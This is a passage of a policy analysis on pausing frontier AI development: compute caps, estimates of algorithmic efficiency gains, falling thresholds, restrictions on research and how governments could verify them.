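The hardest choice is what to do when results are unclear, as they were when OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Righetti's assumption that policymakers will have to prove danger with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's proposal that developers provide evidence of safety. The table applies both approaches to the example developer, with a filter at 10^25 FLOP of new training. In this example, tests of the finished model are inconclusive and none of the experiments starts from that model.

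| Planned activity | Examined? | If the regulator must prove danger | If the developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) New pretraining run | Yes | Continues until a test shows danger | Stops once results become unclear |
| (b) Continued pretraining | Yes | Starts | Doesn't start |
| (c) Forty experiments | No, at 5×10^23 FLOP each | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| (d) Reinforcement learning | Yes | Starts | Doesn't start |

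Requiring proof of safety is more cautious, but it may turn the filter into a ban. The UK's AI safety institute, which Scholefield and colleagues quote, said in 2024 that tests couldn't certify that a system was safe. As long as that is true, a strict regulator would have to refuse almost every capable model above 10^25 FLOP. Requiring proof of danger avoids this, but lets training continue whenever the tests are too weak to show whether a model is dangerous.

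A compromise is to combine capability tests with a compute ceiling that no test result can lift. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes close to this, since inspectors can stop a monitored run below the banned compute level if the model shows worrying abilities. The ceiling limits the damage if the tests miss something, and the tests may catch a dangerous model trained below the ceiling. The verifier then has to count FLOP across the developer's chips and also test its unreleased checkpoints. A domestic regulator could probably do both, but rival states might have to start with the ceiling alone, and set it lower because they can't rely on the tests.

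## How efficiency gains weaken a fixed compute limit

A ceiling in FLOP limits how much arithmetic a developer may do, but the models that fit under it get better every year. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, and it improves as researchers find better methods and data. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, a run of C FLOP after t years matches a larger run today:

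equivalent compute at today's methods = C × g^t

The example developer's finished model took 3×10^26 FLOP, 300 times the draft treaty's cap of 10^24. A run at that cap can match the model after ln(300) ÷ ln(g) years. The table shows this time for four values of g from researchers' estimates, and for two higher caps.

| g | Time until a run of 10^24 FLOP matches the finished model | Same, for 10^25 | Same, for 10^26 | What a run of 10^26 matches after six months |
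|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 years | 3.1 years | 1 year | 1.7×10^26 |
| 6 | 3.2 years | 1.9 years | 7 months | 2.4×10^26 |
| 16 | 2.1 years | 1.2 years | 5 months | 4×10^26 |
| 60 | 1.4 years | 10 months | 3 months | 7.7×10^26 |

With a cap of 10^26 FLOP and g = 16, the company could end even a six-month pause with a new model better than its finished one, without ever exceeding the cap. In a longer pause, a run the size of one of the company's experiments could match the finished model. At g = 6, this would be possible 3.6 years into the pause, and the run would take the cluster 3.5 hours, compared with the equivalent of 88 days for the original.

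A limit in dollars weakens even faster. If g = 6 and the price of a FLOP falls by 30% a year, the same budget buys the equivalent of 8.6 times as much training each year as it did the year before.

### How researchers estimate g

To estimate g, a researcher needs the training compute, release dates and abilities of many models. Companies often keep training compute secret, and most tests of ability become too easy within a few years.

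*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how fast training efficiency improves. It compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold each year. MIRI relied on this figure when it chose its cap of 10^24 FLOP.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho puts the 95% interval for that estimate at 1.5 to 64. He also acknowledges a serious flaw in his statistical model, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times lower. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out post-training, where much of the recent progress happened.

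Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put models on a common scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 sets of tests. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in ability from more compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. To find k, they needed models that differed in compute but shared the same methods. Only three families of Meta's Llama models provided enough data, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. Among leading models that developers hadn't distilled from others, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

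g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends heavily on twelve models from one company. The Llama 2 family alone gives g = 4, the Llama 3.1 family alone gives g = 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

The same calculation suggests that freezing compute without restricting research would have allowed more than half of the progress at the frontier to continue. Ability there rose by 0.55 units a year in total, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods and data would have added about 0.3 units a year even if compute had stayed constant. The second figure is uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5.

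MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts g much higher, at 16 to 60. Scher, who made the estimate, compared models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten tests. For each of a dozen score levels, he drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and each line gives a yearly rate. The median rate is 16, and an average using weights Scher chose himself is about 60.

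The full version, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, lists rates from 2 to about 30,000 for individual levels. At the level with the highest rate, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to qualify, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. As Scher says, nobody had made training ten times more efficient in that week. A commenter objected that two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, drove the whole result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew the claim but had other objections that are harder to dismiss. Developers increasingly tune models for popular tests, and newer models may need less training compute partly because they use more compute on each answer.

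After weighing other evidence, Scher expects g = 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is 10, with an interval of 2 to 50. The central estimates differ by a factor of two, but both intervals are far too wide for a treaty to rely on a single number.

In one of Scher's comparisons, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better on the tests than Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had released about seven and a half months earlier. The newer model took about 7.8×10^23 FLOP to train, a tenth as much as the older one. The draft treaty's cap would have forbidden the weaker model and allowed the stronger one, as with Falcon 180B and Llama-3 8B.

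### Catching up with an old model and passing it

Scher estimates how quickly developers catch up, measured by how fast the compute needed to reach an existing model's ability falls. Catching up may be faster than advancing the frontier to abilities no model has yet, because developers can train on an existing model's output and know the goal is achievable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that published rates may not be comparable. Three estimates, each a factor of about 3 or 4 a year, look consistent, but one of them describes the cost of running models instead of training them.

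How much distillation weakens a compute cap depends heavily on whether the cap counts the teacher model's training. Ho describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute used to train the original. Most of that saving disappears if the total includes the teacher's training. A cap that excludes this training, as the European Commission's rules do, would therefore weaken at something like Scher's catch-up rate. Counting it, as Aguirre would, removes one of the quickest ways to catch up, though methods would still improve.

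Distillation is also limited by the strength of the teacher model. A student model can get close to its teacher with little compute, but a developer that has never trained a stronger model has none to copy. If everyone obeyed a cap of 10^24 FLOP, new models might approach the existing frontier within a year or two and then improve more slowly.

The rate a negotiator should use depends on the purpose of the pause. Planning for a g of 16 or more is safer if the pause is meant to keep new models weaker than existing ones. Estimates of 6 to 10 are probably more relevant if it is meant to prevent a model stronger than any that exists. Even then, catching up would be a problem if the best existing models were already dangerous, because many more people could afford to build similar ones.

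### Whether progress would slow without large runs

All these estimates come from years in which developers kept increasing their compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the measured gain depended on that growth.

They trained small networks of two kinds: LSTMs, an older design for processing text, and transformers, the design behind today's language models. To reach an easy performance target, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. For a harder target, which both networks needed more compute to reach, the advantage grew to 29 times. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for the training compute of notable models in 2023:

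| Change in method | Compute saved at 1.3×10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The total gain for 2012 to 2023 corresponds to a g of 2.1. The first two changes, whose benefit depends on scale, together account for 88% of that gain, measured by summing the logarithms of the factors. At a scale of only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period may have been 20-fold, or a g of about 1.3.

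Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Some methods help more at larger scale, and developers stop gaining that extra benefit if compute stops growing. If nobody is allowed to do large training runs, researchers also can't easily discover methods that work only in them.

This is a good reason to expect g to fall during a pause, but the evidence is limited. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. The draft treaty's cap is also about 77 times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the total gain of 3,360. Developers under that cap could still use any method that improves efficiency at 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP, and would lose only the advantages that appear above 10^24 FLOP. The slow rate at 10^16 FLOP is weak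 evidence of how quickly their efficiency would improve.

Better data may matter more than better network designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Using both gave a g of only 1.57. At that rate, it would be 12.6 years before a run of 10^24 FLOP could match the example developer's finished model.

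That figure is probably too low for larger runs. Patel and Han acknowledge that their experiments were too small to show many of the gains, and they didn't study synthetic data or reinforcement learning. They also point out that most of the datasets were selected from the same collection of web pages, so better filtering can't keep helping forever. But filtering data doesn't require a large run, so a compute cap would do little to stop it. AI systems might also take over filtering experiments and speed them up.

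Two other observations suggest that progress wouldn't stop. Ho notes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Barnett, in an earlier study that Scher cites, found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took no more than about 10^21 FLOP to develop. A long pause on large runs would probably reduce g, but negotiators would be unwise to count on it.

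### A schedule or an expert body

The simplest remedy is to write a falling cap into the agreement, dividing it each year by the g that negotiators expect. A cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls sixfold a year would be 1.7×10^23 after one year and 4.6×10^21 after three. Developers would know the limit for any future date, and governments would not have to vote for each reduction.

Choosing the rate is difficult. If the schedule uses g = 6 and the true figure is 16, developers could train models after three years with the equivalent of 19 times the intended compute. If it uses 16 and the true figure is 3, the cap after three years would be about 150 times stricter than necessary and would forbid a lot of harmless work.

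The schedule should also start when the negotiators choose the cap, because methods keep improving while governments ratify the agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected a delay of one to two years and allowed for a g of 3. If g is 20, as Scher later estimated, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of 2×10^25 FLOP using the methods available at the time of writing after one year, and 4×10^26 FLOP after two. The second figure is more than the example developer used for its finished model, so the treaty might fail from its first day to keep new models below the frontier.

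An expert body could instead adjust the cap as evidence arrives. Scher and colleagues' proposal would let negotiators and, later, the treaty's institutions change the thresholds. The proposed technical body would be well placed to estimate g because it would see the records of every monitored run. It could compare models trained with 10^23 FLOP this year with those trained with the same compute last year, but it couldn't measure progress that somebody kept secret.

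Discretion works best against sudden jumps in efficiency. If researchers published a method that cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold, the body could lower the cap the same day, while a fixed schedule would take more than a year to catch up even at g = 6. But an emergency change lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it, so either the United States or China could restore the old cap by doing nothing. The example developer would then need only seven hours to train a model at 10^24 FLOP with the new method.

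It would be safer to reverse that default, so that an emergency reduction stays in force until both countries agree to lift it. A government might object that the body could then shut down the country's industry without the government's consent. As a compromise, the cap could fall on a moderate schedule that the body has the power to speed up. Slowing it down would require both countries' approval, so whoever wanted more training would have to secure agreement.

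### Each reduction reaches smaller sites

Lowering the cap can offset improvements in training methods, but it makes the cap harder to enforce because fewer chips are needed to reach it. A single H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.2×10^22 FLOP in a year. The table shows how many H100s would reach each cap in a year. If g is 10, Ho's best guess, the cap has to move down one row every year.

| Cap | H100s that reach it in a year | Approximate power | Size |
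|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 8 MW | A large data centre |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 0.8 MW | 100 standard eight-chip servers |
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 80 kW | Ten servers |
| 10^23 FLOP | 8 | 8 kW | One server |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1 | 1 kW | One chip |

If the cap is 10^26 FLOP, inspectors can concentrate on large sites. If it is 10^24 FLOP, any data centre above 0.1 MW could exceed it in a year if filled with AI chips. If it is 10^23 FLOP, an ordinary office server is enough to exceed it.

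The limit on unmonitored hardware has to shrink as well. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only six months to reach 10^23. To keep the five-year margin, the limit would have to fall to one or two chips, which would bring many small companies and university departments under inspection.

Barnett argues that governments can lower the threshold on monitored clusters as dangerous models need less compute to train, but that doing so would make more training runs on unmonitored clusters illegal without preventing them. He expects compute-based control to become infeasible if progress continues long enough, for example if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A falling cap therefore delays dangerous models, and the length of the delay depends on g.

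### Slowing the improvement itself

Limits on research would slow the efficiency gains themselves. If they cut g from 6 to 1.5, it would take 14 years instead of 3.2 before a run of 10^24 FLOP could match the example developer's finished model, and inspectors could leave the cap unchanged for much longer. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research.

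The draft treaty's list of approved methods would nearly stop efficiency from improving in monitored runs, if inspectors recognised every new method. Efficiency could still improve in runs below 10^22 FLOP and in any run on hidden chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute admits that it would be gambling that illicit research won't make 10^22 FLOP enough to train a superintelligence. A run of that size would match the example developer's finished model after 9.4 years at g = 3, or after 3.7 years at g = 16.

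A ban on research into more efficient training methods fails as soon as one group breaks it and publishes the result. A falling compute cap still restrains a developer that has secretly found a better method, though less tightly than before. A long pause needs both, because research limits slow efficiency gains and a falling cap offsets the gains that still occur.

### Losses that are hard to reverse

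Barnett's August 2026 paper lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| Barnett's rating | What governments could lose or face |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new training paradigms and heavier use of inference; the development or release of catastrophically dangerous models; the release of AI that can operate autonomously |
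| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or new production; distributed training; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Subverted chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence |

The difference between methods and chips makes sense. Governments can search for hidden chips, and any they miss eventually wear out, but a published training method lasts indefinitely and anyone can copy it. The rating is less convincing for methods a company has kept secret, because a government could still stop those from spreading.

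In Barnett's analysis, a failure of research restrictions is difficult to reverse and can directly cause algorithmic progress and better distributed training. Algorithmic progress can in turn lead to a catastrophically dangerous model, and it makes distributed training and untracked chips more dangerous. If governments wait to restrict research until a compute cap visibly fails, the damage may therefore be permanent.

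These ratings are Barnett's judgement, and he doesn't offer a way to measure them. He also helped write the draft treaty, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether governments need one. He admits that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, and concludes that governments should act early. That conclusion is easiest to accept for cheap measures, such as keeping track of chips, that leave the decision about a pause open.

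A compute cap set too high is harder to correct than one set too low, because lowering it later won't remove the models that developers have already trained. A cap that is too low delays research and loses developers business, but negotiators can raise it later.

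## Whether smaller training runs and research may continue

A cap on large training runs still permits small ones, and developers use small runs to find many of the methods that let them do more under the cap. Negotiators therefore have to decide which research may continue during a pause. For the example developer, they have to decide whether to allow activity (c), its forty experiments of 5×10^23 FLOP each.

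### What developers learn from small runs

Engineers mostly use small runs to test methods. They train two models that differ in one respect, such as the order of the data, and keep the change if it lowers the prediction error. These tests can take very little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind 36 methods that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4×10^19 FLOP in total, on one machine with eight chips. A single experiment by the example developer uses 12,500 times that total.

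Small runs also help to predict how a large run will behave. The developer trains a series of models of increasing size and fits a curve to the results:

prediction error = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α come from the fit. Each of the example developer's experiments is a thousandth the size of its new pretraining run, so the developer has to extrapolate the curve across a thousandfold increase in compute. With α = 0.093, the value from Gundlach and colleagues, that increase removes 47% of the avoidable error. With α = 0.154, the value from the Chinchilla paper, which used different data, it removes 65%. A developer therefore has to fit the curve to its own data and methods, and a verifier can't check the forecast with a curve fitted to someone else's.

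Safety researchers train small models too. They might plant a hidden fault in one to see whether their tests detect it. Other small runs produce finished tools, such as a model that reads medical scans.

### How much compute goes to experiments

The best available figure for a frontier developer is still Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, which is that about 90% of research spending went to work other than final runs. This is an upper limit for experiments, because not all of that work was experimental. If the work outside final runs used chips half as efficiently as the final runs did, it would account for about 82% of the FLOP.

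*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports similar results from direct measurements on a set of language models. Experiments and failed runs used 68.5% of the compute in pretraining and more than 91% in every stage of post-training.

Many experiments are tiny. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) examines the development of Moshi, a speech model. Excluding the runs for its language model, 42% of runs used less than one chip-day each, and together they used almost no compute. In post-training, runs of less than one chip-year accounted for 60% of the compute. If Moshi's chips were comparable to H100s, much of that work would have stayed below the draft treaty's monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which one H100 would take about ten months to reach.

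### From free experiments to banned research

Suppose twenty of the forty experiments test new training methods, ten are used to forecast the results of the new pretraining run, six are safety research on the finished model, and four train models to read medical scans.

The most permissive rule doesn't restrict anything below the cap. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the company could run all forty without telling anyone, or about 1,250 like them if it did nothing else for six months. Anthropic's November pause was similarly permissive, since Anthropic continued its small-scale research.

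A stricter rule adds a middle band in which runs need notice and approval. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts this band between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which covers all forty experiments. Each experiment takes the whole cluster only 3.5 hours. If inspectors spent two days on each, one after another, the company would wait 80 days to do six days of computing. It could avoid the reviews by cutting each experiment's compute by a factor of just over fifty, but its forecasts would become less reliable. The draft also lets the treaty's technical body presume approval for some kinds of run, including medical technology, so the four medical models might start sooner.

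A technique whitelist goes further by limiting runs in the draft's middle band to approved methods. This stops the twenty tests of new methods, but the ten forecasts could continue with familiar ones. The list has to cover ways of selecting and generating data as well as network design, because the draft counts them all as methods. An inspector only has to recognise whether a method is on the list, which is easier than judging whether it is dangerous. But the list doesn't apply below 10^22 FLOP, which is 250 times the compute that the transformer experiments used.

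The strictest option forbids research that raises general capability at any scale. Article VIII of the draft restricts:

- methods that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable, or dramatically reduce the compute they need;
- training methods that spread the work outside monitored sites or evade the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

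The technical body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which it would monitor, and "prohibited" work, which nobody would be allowed to conduct, fund, host, teach or publish. Research on particular applications would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

| Rule | 20 tests of new methods | 10 forecasts | 6 safety experiments | 4 medical models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything below 10^24 FLOP is free | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
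| Approval needed above 10^22 FLOP | Need approval | Need approval | Need approval | Need approval, perhaps presumed |
| Only listed techniques | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed with listed methods | Allowed with listed methods |
| No research that raises general capability | Forbidden | Up to the technical body | Disputed | Allowed |

Scher and colleagues include Article VIII partly because methods can improve suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. But the words "significantly" and "dramatically" leave a lot to judgement in a treaty that otherwise relies on numbers. Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested cut compute by less than a factor of two. A researcher could argue that each was too small to count, even if together they produced a large gain.

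The draft treaty would also restrict the six safety experiments. They train an existing model, so the separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies, and each uses five times that much. The exemption clause mentions runs above 10^24 FLOP and runs in the middle band, but not the cap on existing models. Unless negotiators add that cap to the clause, safety researchers may have to use a fifth of the compute or study weaker models.

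Another approach limits how much research a company does. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests reserving some of each company's compute for customers and some for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the project's example shares as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for capability research. Over six months, that 5% would give the example developer about 3.1×10^25 FLOP, enough for the forty experiments but not for its reinforcement learning as well. Reserving all compute for customers would amount to a pause, but it would also end the safety research.

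### The case for letting experiments continue

A pause is less useful if it forbids the safety research it was meant to make time for. Gan, an economist, models a company that divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. In his scenario, the final model's monthly risk of catastrophe starts at about 57 times the permitted level. With all compute devoted to safety research, halving the risk takes 2.9 months, so the company needs at least 17 months to comply. If safety research were half as productive, the minimum would be 34 months, longer than the 30 months the scenario allows for development. The figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

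Continued research also makes a pause easier to accept. Hospitals and weather services would keep getting better tools, and companies could give their staff other work. Under the think tank IFP's definition of "pacing", companies would get incentives to move compute and people into new applications or safety research when automated AI research crosses a risk threshold.

Giving researchers work that the pause allows may also keep them out of secret projects. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers employed in peaceful work.

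### Whether a pause stores up progress

The main objection is that developers could save up better methods and use them all at once when the pause ends. Suppose that after two years of small runs, the example developer has methods that cut the compute it needs by a factor of four. Its planned run of 5×10^26 FLOP would then produce a model that used to take 2×10^27 FLOP. Without a pause, the same progress would probably have arrived through several models, and people could have studied each before the next. The jump would be larger if chip production continues. In Gan's scenario, a company's compute quadruples in a year, which doubles the speed of its capability research.

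Findings from small runs sometimes fail at large scale, which would make the jump smaller. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded from fairly small models that developers should use most of any extra compute to add parameters rather than data. Chinchilla later showed that this was wasteful. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's approach and Chinchilla's are about equally efficient at the scale of the original experiments, and that the difference in efficiency appears only in larger runs.

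Savings from different methods also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, the total saving was a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings had predicted 21.7. A developer that multiplies the savings from its discoveries during a pause, without testing them together, will probably overestimate the total saving.

But researchers limited to small runs would look for methods that work well at that scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past methods may have favoured large runs because companies kept scaling up, and that a long compute limit might lead to algorithms better suited to small runs. Such methods might add little to the jump when the pause ends, but they would weaken the cap while it lasts. Existing estimates of progress don't settle this. Ho and colleagues, for example, assume in their main calculation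 that better methods help equally at every scale, and leave the alternative to future work.

How much a pause slows research also depends on the size of the experiments it permits. Barnett found that the compute used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that needed almost none. If that continues, the median new method will take about 10^24 FLOP to develop in 2028. Allowing only runs below 10^22 FLOP might then slow research considerably, while a cap of 10^24 would still allow at least half of such methods to be developed. His figures cover only published pretraining methods and omit failed attempts, so finding a method takes more compute than they indicate. But researchers short of compute would probably learn to use less.

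Governments can also limit the jump by ending the pause gradually. A developer would want larger trials before it risked hundreds of millions of dollars on an untested method, so governments could raise the cap tenfold at a time and examine the models trained at each step. Gan's model suggests another exit rule. After a one-year delay, a company has four times as much compute, so it can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The rest could go to safety research or customers. Either rule has to bind companies after the pause formally ends, so negotiators should agree on it at the start. With such a rule, stored progress is a weak reason to ban experiments during a six-month pause, but in a pause of many years, better methods weaken the cap long before the pause ends.

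### How governments could verify a research ban

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), Scher asks what evidence would show that countries were obeying restrictions like those in Article VIII, but doesn't try to settle which research to ban. The potential violators he considers include secret state projects, established AI companies, and academics or small groups acting out of conviction. He lists 28 mechanisms, a few of which would prevent violations rather than detect them.

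| Purpose | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Research leaves few physical traces |
| Monitor declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | Inspectors must know that the organisation exists and see all its work |
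| Check declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring of what people ask models to do | Hidden chips escape, and much of the technology isn't ready |
| Stop research tools from spreading | 3 | Security for model parameters, algorithms and data | A valuable secret may be small enough to remember |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective against secret projects. He cites the example of the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, he prefers automated checks of code and of requests sent to models, with people reviewing only suspicious cases.

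Scher also thinks that inspectors should check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret group could develop a method on a few chips, but it would want a large cluster to exploit it. Most large clusters would be monitored, so inspectors could see the undeclared technique in use. Tests of finished models might provide another clue, since an unexplained gain in ability suggests that somebody has broken the rules on compute or research. Scher treats such a gain as grounds for an investigation rather than proof.

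A research ban is more workable because few people can advance the frontier, probably tens of thousands. Most people also obey the law, and investors would avoid illegal research. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

About half of the methods in Barnett's study needed no more than eight H100s, and governments could not reliably find a cluster that small. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s would take five years to complete one of the example developer's experiments. A secret group could therefore discover new methods on such a cluster but would struggle to test them at a useful scale.

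This would change if AI systems became good enough to do the research themselves. A secret project would then need chips but no human experts, so there would be fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is uncertain how easy verification would be. His caution is justified because he ranks the mechanisms by informal judgement and hasn't tested them. He also warns that governments could misuse them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

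The law is also uncertain. American law treats nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment anyone creates them, even in private. Scher and colleagues note that the US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb.

### Why outsiders struggle to recognise safety research

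An exemption for safety research works only if inspectors can distinguish safety research from capability research, and they often can't do so from the code. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as research into making AI do what people want, but it also helped turn base models into commercial assistants. An inspector who approved the early experiments because of their safety purpose would have missed their effect on capability.

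Inspectors also have to decide whether to allow research before anyone knows its results. Scher proposes that researchers register their plans in advance, but acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

Good compute records don't solve this problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that frontier companies are likely to track their compute meticulously, and that the main difficulty is sorting it by use. A verifier could confirm that the example developer's six safety experiments used 3×10^24 FLOP, but would have to rely on the company's word that they were safety research. If the law reserved 25% of compute for safety research and left 5% for capability research, the company would gain a lot by labelling capability experiments as safety research. Gan's model avoids the problem by assuming that safety research adds nothing to capability.

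Publishing safety research would let independent experts judge it, and Gan lists published safety research among the things a regulator would need to see. But if a safety result also showed how to train a stronger model, publishing it would give everyone the method. The technical body could review such results confidentially, though fewer experts could then check its decisions.

Inspectors could also measure the effect directly by repeating an experiment with and without the new method and comparing the two models' abilities. With 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, this would take about a month for each of the example developer's experiments, so checking all six safety experiments would take almost half a year. Inspectors could still miss a method that helps only larger models.
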